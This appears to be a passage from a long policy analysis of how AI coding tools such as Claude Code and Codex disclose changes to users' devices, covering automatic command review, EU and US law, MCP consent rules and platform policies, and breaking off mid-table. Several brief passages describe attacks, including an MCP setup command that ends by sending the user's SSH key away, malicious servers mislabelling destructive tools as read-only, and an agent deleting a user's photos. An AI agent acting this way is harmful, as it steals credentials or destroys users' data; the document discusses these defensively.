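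Letting the reviewing model make these decisions can still be reasonable, since it stopped far more planted commands than the testers did and users can print its default rules with `claude auto-mode defaults`. But people consent to this only if they know about it, and many will have seen only a single notice. In Manual mode, many of Claude Code's prompts for shell commands also include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Like "don't ask again", this option may tempt people who are tired of prompts.

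Codex combines automatic review with a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent decides only whether Codex may exceed the sandbox's limits on files and network access. Other commands stay within those limits, so a user can know in advance what most commands can access. OpenAI reports that sessions with automatic review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. As with people's approval rates, this percentage doesn't measure how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

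Both companies could also use the reviewing model to inform users. In Anthropic's March test, the quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second cleared nearly all of those flagged. Claude Code could list these cleared actions at the end of a session, with the reasons for allowing them. The list might still contain dozens of actions after a long task, but it would be much shorter than the full log.

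## What does the law require software to disclose before it changes a user's device?

Adopting designs like these is mostly voluntary, but the law already requires some disclosure. In the EU, a company generally needs informed consent before it stores or reads information on a user's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The US has no equally broad federal rule, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against companies that installed software without adequate notice. Most of these laws are much older than coding agents, and they apply fairly well to installers and background activity but rather poorly to the changes an agent makes during a task.

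### The EU rule on storing and reading information

In the EU, Article 5(3) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive covers any "storing of information" on a user's device and any access to information already stored there. Before doing either, a company must clearly explain what it will do and why, and then get the user's consent. The rule is often called the cookie law because it led to the consent banners on websites, but it isn't limited to cookies.

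There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need consent for storage or access that only serves to transmit a communication over a network, or that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested.

Consent must meet the standard of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the website had already ticked did not count as consent to cookies. Leaving a default setting unchanged therefore isn't enough to give consent where the rule applies. The court also held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

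The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published guidelines on the rule's technical scope. The final version describes a user's device as part of their private sphere and confirms that the rule extends beyond cookies (EDPB, 2024). The rule covers storing information on a user's device and accessing information on it.

The Board interprets all three broadly. Laptops count as users' devices, and either storage or access alone is enough, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*, a law firm's summary of the 2023 draft. Instructing software on the device to generate information also counts as storing it, according to Clym's *New guideline on the ePrivacy Directive open for public consultation*. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023), an article by lawyers,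 warns that such a broad reading may have unintended consequences and notes that the final version changed little.

The guidelines aren't binding on courts. They help establish whether the rule covers an action, but they leave out the exceptions, so they don't show whether the company needed consent for it.

### Reform has not changed the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving much of this from the ePrivacy Directive to the GDPR. New GDPR provisions would have applied instead of Article 5(3) when the user was an individual and the information led to the processing of personal data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move away from a preventive rule that protects the device itself.

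The member states' governments rejected the plan and announced on 21 October that they had agreed their own position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (Rijo, 2026), their position would keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive and exempt six purposes from consent: transmission, providing services the user asked for, counting a service's own audience, measuring media audiences, technical security, and measuring ads matched to a page's content. The storage or access would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" the purpose.

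None of this was law yet in early December 2026, so the existing rule still applied. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February.

The Commission's proposal would have kept a browser manifest under Article 5(3), because the manifest contains no personal data, but moved telemetry linked to a person to the GDPR. The Council's version would keep both under Article 5(3), although its exemptions for security and audience measurement might cover some telemetry.

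### Telemetry and requested packages

The table applies the current rule to three things that coding tools and related apps do. No court has ruled on any of them, so the table's conclusions are interpretations of the rule's text.

| Case | Does the rule cover it? | Is it strictly necessary for what the user requested? | Is consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop writes browser manifests | Probably, as storage | Hardly, for someone who only wants to chat | Probably |
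| A tool sends usage metrics to its maker | Probably, as access | Hardly, if the tool works without them | Probably |
| An agent installs a package the user asked for | Probably, as storage | Yes, including the packages it depends on | Probably not |

Article 5(3) doesn't require separate consent for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user requested. This exception covers sending the user's request and some of their files to a model, because a coding agent can't work without doing so. It doesn't cover usage metrics, which may help the maker improve the product but aren't strictly necessary, since Claude Code and other tools keep working when users turn them off.

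A maker could answer that some metrics never involve the user's device. If Anthropic measures how long a request takes on its own servers, for example, it reads nothing from the user's computer. Metrics that the tool calculates locally are harder to exclude from the rule. JD Supra's *A cookie is not just a cookie* explains that, under the draft guidelines, the rule may apply once someone accesses the results of local processing over a network.

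If the rule applies, neither an off switch described in the documentation nor a notice like Docker Agent's counts as consent. A question like Claude-mem's could count, if the user sees it.

Claude Code also checks website names against a blocklist, which is harder to judge. The check protects users when Claude fetches a page for them, but they can turn it off and still fetch pages. The Council's security exemption might settle the question, depending on its conditions.

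Packages raise fewer problems if they do what the user expects. Someone who asks an agent to install Datasette has asked it to put files on their computer, and Datasette can't run without its dependencies. If an install script copies a login key, the obvious person to hold responsible would be the package's author or whoever tampered with the package.

It is much less clear how Article 5(3) applies when the agent edits the user's shell configuration while setting up a project. The rule makes sense for a company that knows what it is about to store, but it gives little guidance on whether the agent's maker "stores" whatever its model writes while following the user's instructions.

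### Did Claude Desktop's manifests break the rule?

Hanff called the registrations a direct breach of Article 5(3). In his post on That Privacy Guy, he expected Anthropic to reply that the bridge did nothing until an extension called it, and argued that this would be no defence. He is right, because the rule applies to storing information, whether or not the stored file does any harm.

He weakens his case by also calling the helper program a breach. The helper is included in Claude Desktop, which he chose to install. He has a much stronger complaint about the manifests and folders that the app created for other companies' browsers.

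The best counterargument is that every desktop app consists of many files, and people who install an app have asked for all of them. Claude Desktop can control a browser, so a file that prepares for this could be part of the service they requested. If each such file needed separate consent, 1Password and many ordinary installers would be breaking the law too. The manifests also collected nothing, whereas the directive mainly concerns intrusions into people's private lives.

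The exception fits files that the app needs to run. It fits the manifests less well, because someone who installs Claude Desktop to chat hasn't explicitly requested browser control. The app could also have waited for that request, as Claude Code now does. It is also hard to see how registering with Opera could be strictly necessary when Anthropic listed Opera as unsupported. The exception probably does cover the manifest in Chrome's folder for a user who had turned on Claude in Chrome.

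So Hanff's claim is plausible, at least for the browsers that were unsupported or not installed, but the breach is much less clear-cut than he says. No regulator or court is known to have ruled on it. Regulators have applied the rule beyond websites. In December 2022, France's data protection authority fined Apple €8 million for using advertising identifiers on iPhones without valid consent. But that case involved advertising, and a regulator might give a dormant file a much lower priority.

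### Sony BMG and software that hid itself

The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unlike Article 5(3), this test requires actual or likely harm.

In the leading case on hidden installation, the record company Sony BMG sold music CDs that installed copy-protection software when someone played them on a Windows computer. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007), one version, XCP, hid itself from Windows in a way that malicious programs could also use to hide. Another, MediaMax 5.0, could let someone with limited access take full control of the computer. On many discs, a media player also reported what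 people listened to and showed them ads.

The FTC charged that Sony BMG acted unfairly by installing software that created these risks without adequate notice and consent, and by giving people no reasonable way to find or remove it. People couldn't have avoided the harm because they didn't know the software existed. The FTC also charged the company with deception for not adequately disclosing the monitoring or the limits on copying.

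Sony BMG settled without admitting that it had broken the law. It separately agreed to pay 39 states $4.25 million, according to Kaplan's *Sony BMG settles with FTC*.

The settlement shows what disclosure the FTC considered adequate. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) allowed Sony BMG to install copy-protection software only after an on-screen disclosure that the user couldn't avoid, in language an ordinary consumer would understand. The user then had to click a button clearly labelled as starting the installation. Sony BMG also had to disclose that the software would send data, and get the user's agreement, before it sent any.

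The order also banned hidden files and misleading file names. Sony BMG's uninstaller had to remove the program and every file the program had added or created later, and restore anything it had changed. The only exception was the record of how many copies someone had made, which could stay if Sony BMG had said so on the screen before installation and the record did no harm to the computer.

Few coding tools would meet that definition. Claude Code, for example, leaves its settings and session history behind, though some users will want to keep them. Undoing everything an agent changed during its tasks would be even harder, because usually nobody has a complete record.

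The order binds only Sony BMG, covers only software on its CDs, and can end in June 2027. It is also a poor precedent for a case against Anthropic over the manifests. The FTC's chairman said at the time that "installations of secret software that create security risks are intrusive and unlawful", but nobody has shown that Claude Desktop's helper had a security flaw comparable to the one in Sony BMG's software.

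The FTC also did not object to every use of the hiding technique. *The Magnificence of the Disaster*, a law review article about the affair, mentions that some antivirus makers had used the same kind of cloaking to protect their programs from attack. Similarly, native messaging is common in legitimate software.

### Why a disclosure in the licence did not help Sears

Unlike Sony BMG, which hid its software, the retailer Sears accurately described in writing what its software did, but the FTC still charged Sears with deception.

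From about April 2007 to January 2008, Sears offered people $10 to install a market research program on their computers. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the program collected sensitive information such as online bank statements, prescription records and video rental records. It also monitored people's secure sessions on other companies' websites and some of their offline activity.

Sears did tell people during installation, outside the privacy policy, that the program would track their "online browsing", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles With Sears Over the Company’s Online Tracking Software*. The full description was in a long document combining the privacy statement and licence agreement, and Research Live's *FTC raps Sears over website tracking software* puts the tracking notice at the 75th line.

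The FTC accepted that the program worked substantially as that document described, as Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking* explains. But it argued that the more visible description was deceptive because it left out the extent of the tracking, which would have mattered to people deciding whether to install the program. Someone who reads "online browsing" probably expects the program to record which websites they visit, not their bank statements. A correct description 75 lines down doesn't correct that impression if hardly anyone reads that far.

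The FTC acted against a company that lawyers at Mondaq thought had fully disclosed what it did. The lawyers found this striking, understandably, because companies had long relied on licence agreements for disclosure. But the FTC was probably right that people rarely read these agreements closely. Hardly any participants in Good and colleagues' study said they often read licences thoroughly.

The settlement required Sears to disclose clearly what any future tracking software would monitor, record or transmit. Sears had to do this before installation and separately from any licence agreement, and also state whether a third party would use the data (FTC, 2009). The FTC had already made similar demands of the adware companies Zango and Direct Revenue, whose settlements it mentioned in a letter about the Sony BMG order (FTC, 2007).

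If a coding tool has an important effect that users wouldn't expect, disclosing it only in the documentation may therefore not protect the tool's maker. A prompt that mentions only "anonymous usage data" would be risky if the tool also uploaded source code. Claude Code asks before it uploads a session transcript, which is much closer to what the FTC wanted from Sears.

Ordinary telemetry is less likely to cause trouble. In 2018, the FTC approved a request from Sears to modify the order, as *FTC approves Sears Holdings Management Corporation petition* reports. The modified order's definition of tracking software excluded apps that recorded only their own configuration, whether they worked properly and how people used them. Most of the metrics described in makers' documentation would fit that exception. The EU has no such exception, so the same metrics could be acceptable to the FTC and still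 require consent in France.

Sears also settled, so no court tested the FTC's argument.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

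The FTC is again using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. But nothing in these reports links the inquiry to what the companies' tools install or change on users' computers, and a subpoena is a demand for evidence that doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

### Spyware and computer misuse laws

Several US states have spyware laws. California's 2004 law prohibits certain uses of software placed on a consumer's computer, such as changing the browser's home page or collecting personal information "through intentionally deceptive means". Deliberately giving no notice of an installation can count as deceptive means, but only if the omission is material and intended to deceive. Texas passed a similar law in 2005 and sued Sony BMG under it the same year.

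These laws would be hard to use against the maker of a coding tool that documents its effects, or one that merely forgot to document them. Claude Desktop's manifests didn't change a home page or collect anything, and there is no evidence that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. The attacker who tampered with the Claude Code extension is a much more obvious target.

Hanff also claimed that the manifests broke "a multitude" of computer misuse laws, but named none. eWeek reported this as a violation of EU computer misuse laws, which mixes up his two claims. The ePrivacy Directive is an EU privacy law, while computer misuse falls mostly under national criminal law.

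Computer misuse laws depend on whether access was authorised. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the second prohibition to people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, so it doesn't cover people who misuse access they already have.

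Someone who installs Claude Desktop authorises it to run with their account's privileges, and the operating system lets that account write to Brave's folder, so Anthropic could argue that no area was off limits. Hanff could answer that he never agreed to any change in Brave, even if macOS allowed it. His answer has some force on consent, but it would be a weak basis for a prosecution, because a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise access to a computer when someone intentionally gets past a security measure, and Claude Desktop didn't have to get past one.

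An agent's mistakes are even harder to fit into these laws. When an agent deletes a folder of photos while tidying up a project, the user has authorised it to delete files, and neither the user nor the maker intended it to delete the photos. Criminal law helps against people who plant malicious code in packages, but it does little to make honest companies explain what their tools do.

### EU rules on products

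Three newer EU laws apply to software as a product. None requires a tool to list every change it makes, but the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest.

| Law | What it requires that matters here | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: incidents | Makers must report severe security incidents and inform affected users | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: other duties | Security instructions, a way to turn off automatic updates, removal of data and settings | 11 December 2027 |
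| AI Act: transparency | People must know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers are liable for some damage from defective software, including lost data | Products sold from 9 December 2026 |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers will have to turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, tell users about available updates, and let them postpone updates or opt out. They will also have to explain how to remove the product's data securely. Products will have to be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, though users can opt out. A harness's log already records some of this activity. It is unclear whether the requirement covers files that a shell command opens, and this is perhaps the most important open question in the Act for users.

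The duty to inform users about incidents already applied when Cursor's marketplace served the tampered Claude Code extension in October 2026. An incident is severe if it could introduce malicious code into a user's systems, which seems to describe this attack. The law may therefore have required the notices Cursor sent to affected users in the EU.

The AI Act adds little. It requires disclosure that a system is AI, which anyone who uses a coding agent already knows. The Act has much more detailed rules on instructions and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but an ordinary coding agent isn't one. The start dates for those rules have also moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

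The Product Liability Directive applies after harm has happened. It treats software as a product and lets individuals claim compensation when a defect destroys or corrupts their data, without having to prove that the maker was negligent. Someone whose agent wiped their family photos could have a claim if the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. They couldn't claim for photos they can restore from a backup at no cost. Someone whose password was stolen would struggle to claim for lost data, because they still have the password.

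The directive's preamble states that a company can't avoid liability for a defective product just by listing every conceivable side effect. This gives companies a reason to prevent harm as well as disclose it, and discourages notices that are too exhaustive to inform anyone.

### When an employer installs the tool

Much of this protection is for consumers, but a large share of coding agent users use them at work. California's spyware law covers people who use a computer mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The Product Liability Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The FTC's orders against Sony BMG and Sears were about consumers' computers.

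Article 5(3) is broader because its "users" include people who use a device for business. But consent can come from "the subscriber or user", and on a company laptop the employer may be the subscriber. The directive doesn't specify whose decision counts if the employer wants telemetry and the employee doesn't.

European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer processing their personal data, since refusing could affect their jobs. An employer that processes staff's personal data through a coding agent therefore usually needs a legal basis other than consent under the GDPR, and it must still tell staff what data it collects and why.

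Under computer misuse law, the employer's permission matters most because the employer owns the computer. An employee who installs an agent against company policy can't give that permission by clicking "allow". Freelancers own their laptops and make their own decisions, but the new EU right to compensation for lost data doesn't apply if an agent destroys a client's database on one of those laptops.

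## What do platform rules and technical standards already ask of these tools?

Companies and standards groups also set their own rules that apply to coding tools. The Model Context Protocol has a consent rule for starting programs on a user's computer, Microsoft and Google publish criteria for software they consider unwanted, and several public bodies have issued guidance on agents. The rules that carry a penalty mostly cover installers and background activity, while those that deal directly with what an agent does during a task are voluntary.

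### Starting an MCP server

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server on the user's own machine is an ordinary program, which the harness starts with a command. Some harnesses let people add a server with one click, and whoever set up the button also chose the command. The proposal behind MCP's consent rule warned that harness makers could build one-click setup without realising how risky it was. VS Code and Cursor already showed a consent dialog at the time.

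As of July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a harness with one-click setup to show "the exact command that will be executed, without truncation". The harness must also identify the command as a "potentially dangerous operation that executes code on the user's system" and let the user approve or cancel before anything runs.

Showing the whole command matters because an attacker can put the harmful part at the end. One of the guidance's example commands runs a package and then sends the user's SSH key to a website. A dialog that cut the command off after the package name would hide the theft. But if the code that steals the key were inside the package, the full command would be just `npx` and the package name, and the dialog would look harmless.

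The guidance makes some of the most useful information optional. Harnesses "should" warn that the server will run with the same privileges as the harness and point out commands that touch the home folder or SSH keys, but neither is required. Running the server in a sandbox is also optional.

Even the requirements worded with "must" are hard to enforce. The guidance doesn't assign anyone to check whether harnesses comply and sets no penalty if they don't, and a server can't detect whether the user saw a dialog before the server started. An employer could still make compliance a condition of buying a tool.

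The rule also covers only one-click setup. It does not apply when a user asks an agent for access to a database and the agent adds a server by editing a configuration file, even though the same program may then start in every session.

The protocol has stricter rules for stored consent. Some MCP servers connect other programs to an online service, which may store the user's earlier approval of the server. An attacker's program can use that approval to get access without a new consent screen. These servers must therefore record approval separately for each program that connects through them. The "always allow" buttons in coding agents create a similar problem.

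### Read-only and destructive labels

Once a server is running, the harness has to determine which of its tools need an approval prompt. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach labels called tool annotations, described in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post. The labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a server leaves them out, the tool is treated by default as able to write, destroy and reach outside systems, and as unsafe to repeat.

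The labels are only hints because the server's author writes them and the protocol doesn't guarantee their accuracy. A harness must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. A malicious server could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a harness that repeated the label in a prompt would mislead people when they are least careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, nearly all developers were more willing to allow read-only access.

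Even accurate labels are of limited use, because they describe a whole tool rather than a particular call. A tool that runs shell commands can list a folder or erase it, so its author has to mark it as destructive. The harness then either prompts the user for approval every time the tool lists a folder or ignores the label.

The protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group counts six proposals to change the labels. It is also considering whether to add runtime annotations, which could presumably describe a single call, though the harness would still have to trust whoever wrote them.

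### What Microsoft and Google call unwanted software

Microsoft classifies Windows software as unwanted if it doesn't give users enough choice and control. For example, the software might give no prominent notice of what it does, install other software without making clear how the two are related, or confuse people who try to uninstall it. Software that stores or transmits a user's activities or data must give notice and get consent. Programs that change the browsing experience may use only the methods that the browser supports for extending it.

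When Microsoft decides that a program meets its criteria for unwanted software, its antivirus program, Defender, identifies the program as malware for all Defender users. Microsoft treats what it calls potentially unwanted apps less severely, and says Windows can warn users about them and let them decide whether to go ahead.

Microsoft counts "bundling software" as a type of potentially unwanted app, meaning software that offers to install programs that come from another company or that it doesn't need in order to run. Read literally, this definition covers every coding agent that offers to install a package. Microsoft presumably had in mind older installers that slip in a browser toolbar, and categories written for those installers are a poor fit for a tool whose job includes installing other people's code.

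Google's *Unwanted Software Policy*, in a copy from November 2024, is more specific about system changes. Users must have a meaningful opportunity to review and approve significant changes at installation, and Google suggests listing each proposed settings change. A program that modifies system settings must disclose what it changed and how to undo it. After installation, it shouldn't add software or change settings beyond what it originally offered, except at the "explicit, informed direction of the user".

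How the rule applies to a coding agent depends almost entirely on that exception. It plausibly covers installing Datasette at a developer's request, but probably not editing the shell configuration while setting up a project.

Google can enforce these standards through its advertising business. According to *Unwanted software*, its help page for advertisers, Google rejects ads for software whose makers don't disclose the "full implications" of installing it. If violations continue, Google can suspend the advertiser's account after at least seven days' warning. Disclosures must also make sense to people "who are not proficient in computers or technology". An approval prompt containing only a shell command would fall far short of that, though the requirement applies only to ads and the pages they link to.

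This has little effect on a maker that doesn't advertise with Google. But Google has other means, such as Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites and software. According to eWeek's *Google Safe Browsing Tool to Warn About Unwanted User Data Collection*, Google planned to extend these warnings to Android apps that collected personal data without consent.

### How Claude Code compares with these criteria

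Claude Code is a good test case because Anthropic documents it in detail. Neither Microsoft nor Google is known to have found that it breaks their rules, and an outsider can only estimate how the two companies would apply those rules to it.

Google expects a download to begin when the user clicks a clearly labelled button, and the installer to describe the program's main functions on screen. Claude Code's native installer starts when someone pastes a command into a terminal, which is at least as deliberate as clicking a button. But what they have read about the program by then depends on where they got the command.

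Telemetry is the hardest point to reconcile with Microsoft's criteria, which call for notice and consent, because Claude Code's usage metrics are on by default with Anthropic's own service. Usage patterns seem to fall under what Microsoft calls a user's "activities or data", though Anthropic could argue that metrics without code or file paths don't. Google's policy is more lenient, since it covers only personal information and calls for a clear explanation on the screen. Claude Code asks for permission to upload a transcript, which would probably meet both companies' rules.

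**Updates.** Google wants users to be clearly notified of updates and to have a chance to approve significant ones. Most of Claude Code's frequent updates are probably too minor to need approval. The switch to auto mode in August 2026 was surely significant, because it changed who reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic showed a notice only after a session had started in the new mode.

Claude Code handles changes to other programs well. It now waits for the Claude extension before it connects to a browser, and it uses native messaging, which Chrome supports. Claude Desktop used the same method when it registered with seven browsers, so the method itself shouldn't be a problem under Microsoft's browser rule. The lack of notice that Hanff complained about is harder to reconcile with Google's policy, if Google would count a small manifest as a significant system change.

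**Removal.** Uninstalling Claude Code leaves settings and session history on the disk. Google's policy is mainly about leftovers that keep running and changes to other software, and these files are neither. If the agent edited the shell configuration during a task, that edit also stays, and it does affect other programs. Google wants such changes reversed when the user removes the program. It is unclear whether Google would attribute the edit to Claude Code or to the user who requested the task.

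### The Anti-Spyware Coalition

Software companies faced the same questions about consent twenty years ago. The Anti-Spyware Coalition brought together software companies, security firms and consumer groups in 2005, after an earlier industry group had broken up. That October, as The Register (2005) reported, it agreed on a definition of "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies". The definition covers technologies deployed without appropriate consent, or in ways that impair users' control over any of the following:

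- material changes that affect their experience, privacy or security
- the use of their computer's resources, including which programs are on it
- the collection, use and distribution of their personal information

This is much broader than the usual meaning of spyware, because it can cover a program that collects nothing. It would describe Hanff's complaint about Claude Desktop better than the word "spyware" does, although Anthropic could dispute that a dormant manifest is a "material" change.

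The coalition also published a risk model explaining how security firms decide whether to label a program as spyware, and a process for software makers to dispute a label. It followed these with best practices in early 2007, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Reaches Important Milestone* (2007).

It isn't clear when the coalition stopped operating. Wikipedia's *Anti-Spyware Coalition* describes it in the past tense and lists no document after March 2007. *Anti-Spyware Coalition (ASC)* (2015), an entry in the ConsortiumInfo.org directory of standards groups, still marked it as active but may have been out of date.

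Other groups later took up similar work. According to SecurityWeek, the Clean Software Alliance set out to guide developers away from deceptive practices, and the company AppEsteem certifies apps. As of 2026, AppEsteem's reviews cover what an installer writes to disk, which background processes run and what remains after removal. A coding tool's maker could have its installer reviewed this way, but the review wouldn't help much with commands that a model chooses later.

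### Public guidance on agents

Singapore has published some of the most specific advice on approval prompts. In January 2026, its Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should at least tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for.

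The May 2026 version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or sending a message, and when an agent goes outside its normal scope. It says approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. IMDA also warns that people who "vibe code" may lack the expertise to review what an agent produces.

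IMDA suggests auditing the people who approve actions, for example by tracking how often they refuse and how quickly they answer. A low refusal rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. Planting a few dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, would test for this more directly.

The framework's example of a coding tool is Tencent's CodeBuddy. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, run shell commands or fetch web pages. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, a user has approved a command that downloads a documentation page, and a later version that also writes an unexpected file can trigger a new prompt.

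CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. In IMDA's example, it explains that a long command will back up a database and compress the backup, where it will save the file, and that the original database won't change. This is clearly better than showing the command alone, and would help people who can't read shell commands most. But the explanation also calls the backup "a read-only operation". The command only reads the database, but it writes a new file to the disk. An explanation of `cargo build` would help little unless something had examined the dependencies' scripts first.

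IMDA also advises organisations that buy agents to demand that vendors disclose what the agents can do and how they handle data, and to ask for logs of tool calls and access history. Large customers can negotiate for this, but someone who installs an agent on a personal laptop can't.

In July 2026 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and a government advisory council, CIANum, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The paper calls for stronger transparency rules on what agents do or mandatory human approval of the most critical decisions, along with sandboxes and an emergency stop button under the user's control. It gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent and can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still holds the contents. Claude Code's transcripts present users with the same difficulty on a small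 scale.

The French document creates no new duties, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The French National Data Protection Authority and the AI and Digital Council* (2026) calls it exploratory. Spain's authority has also issued guidance, and Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* lists "a false sense of control" among the risks that most concern the authority. Approval prompts can create that impression when they show a command but not its effects. Both authorities are concerned with personal data, and that concern does not extend naturally to a changed setting or an extra program that involves none.

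IMDA refers readers to OWASP, a non-profit software security group, for a catalogue of threats to agents, such as the misuse of tools and privileges. The catalogue can help a maker decide which actions need a warning, but it doesn't give users a right to one. NIST, the US standards institute, also publishes voluntary AI guidance and can't penalise a company for ignoring it.

The table compares who enforces each set of rules and how far it reaches.

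| Rule | Layers of effects covered | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP guidance on local servers | Background, if the user adds a server with one click | Nobody named | No set penalty |
| MCP tool annotations | Task | Nobody; each harness decides what to trust | No set penalty; a false label can mislead the harness |
| Microsoft's software criteria | Installer and background; unclear for tasks | Microsoft, on Windows | Defender identifies the program as malware, or Windows warns the user |
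| Google's software policy | Installer and background; task effects the user didn't knowingly direct | Google | Rejected ads and possible account suspension; warnings in some cases |
| Anti-Spyware Coalition definitions | Installer and background | Nobody today | Formerly, security firms could label the program as spyware |
| Singapore's framework | Mostly task | Nobody; voluntary | No penalty |
| French and Spanish guidance | Personal data in all three | Data protection authorities, but only through the GDPR | No penalty under the guidance itself |
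| OWASP's threat catalogue | Mostly task | Nobody; voluntary | No penalty |

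## What should a disclosure norm require, and what are the objections?

A good disclosure norm would require coding tools to ask users fewer but more important questions. A tool would change other programs only if the user opted in, warn the user before any action with surprising or permanent effects, and record its other actions in a log the user could open. Privacy advocates and researchers have proposed most of these measures, but each proposal covers only part of what a coding tool does.

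### What critics and researchers have proposed

Hanff's proposal is the most detailed one for installers. In his post on That Privacy Guy, he lists seven things Anthropic should have done about Claude Desktop's browser manifests:

- ask at first launch whether the user wants Claude to control their browser
- write a manifest only after the user installs the matching extension
- register only with the browser the user chose
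- list every integration in the app's settings, including programs that start at login, and let the user revoke each one permanently
- document every place where the app writes manifests, and use different file names for different products
- tell existing users about the manifests at the next launch, and let them revoke the registrations with one click
- ask the user the first time an extension tries to start the helper

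Hanff calls all of this standard practice, though 1Password's advance registrations suggest that it isn't entirely standard. Following his full list would also require users to make the same decision up to three times: at first launch, when they install the extension, and when it first connects. Hanff himself argues that installing the extension is already an act of consent. The question at first launch seems the easiest to drop, since few people know by then whether they will want Claude to use their browser.

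The settings list is probably his most valuable idea, because it would also reveal changes that nobody has complained about yet. Permanent revocation would stop an app from restoring a file the user had deleted.

In his cease-and-desist notice, he demanded much less, only that Anthropic remove the manifests and write no more until the user installed the extension. Pieter Arntz of Malwarebytes wrote that users should "at least be made aware" of such changes, so they can weigh the benefits against the risks. Users who knew about a change could object to it, but they would still need a way to refuse it.

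For actions during a task, Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show users whether and how they can reverse an action. If an action can't be reversed, the tool could show a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation. The researchers also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just one action. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may be protecting that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password, and a single "deny" button doesn't distinguish between the two.

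Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, and follow different rules for low-risk, risky and forbidden actions. Agents would also preview what an action will change, keep a record that is as easy to review as a code diff, and let users undo more than code changes. The researchers hypothesize that previews lead to better decisions, and not only to more confidence, but leave this for future studies to test.

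Developers want this kind of information, but many care more about whether the agent does its job. Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, and 66% of the 175 answers mentioned reliable work. About a third (35%) asked to see what the agent does and why, 34% wanted limits on it, and 19% wanted to contain or undo its mistakes. Salerno and colleagues offered ready-made options, and 57.9% of respondents chose lasting information or audit logs. This figure may be higher only because ticking a box is easier than thinking of a feature.

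Michael and Roesner argue that any permission system must be open about when and how it uses a language model to make decisions. They also want users to be able to change permissions at any time. Two of the systems they reviewed adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies, but don't let the user prevent or reverse those adjustments. A tired user who clicked "allow" all afternoon could end up with rules they never wanted.

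Other proposals come from people concerned about AI on phones. EFF, a digital rights group, wants AI built into a device to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and wants users to have an accessible way to turn AI access off. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, proposes letting apps be designated "sensitive" to block AI access, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agents Bypass Every Privacy Setting on Your Phone*. A similar designation could work for coding agents. If a password manager could mark its folder off limits and the operating system enforced this, even users who never read a prompt would benefit.

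### What to show, what to record and what to leave off

Whether a tool should interrupt the user about an effect depends mostly on whether the user would expect it and whether they could undo it. The table applies this test to each layer of effects.

| Situation | Show on screen | Keep available on request | Leave off until the user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
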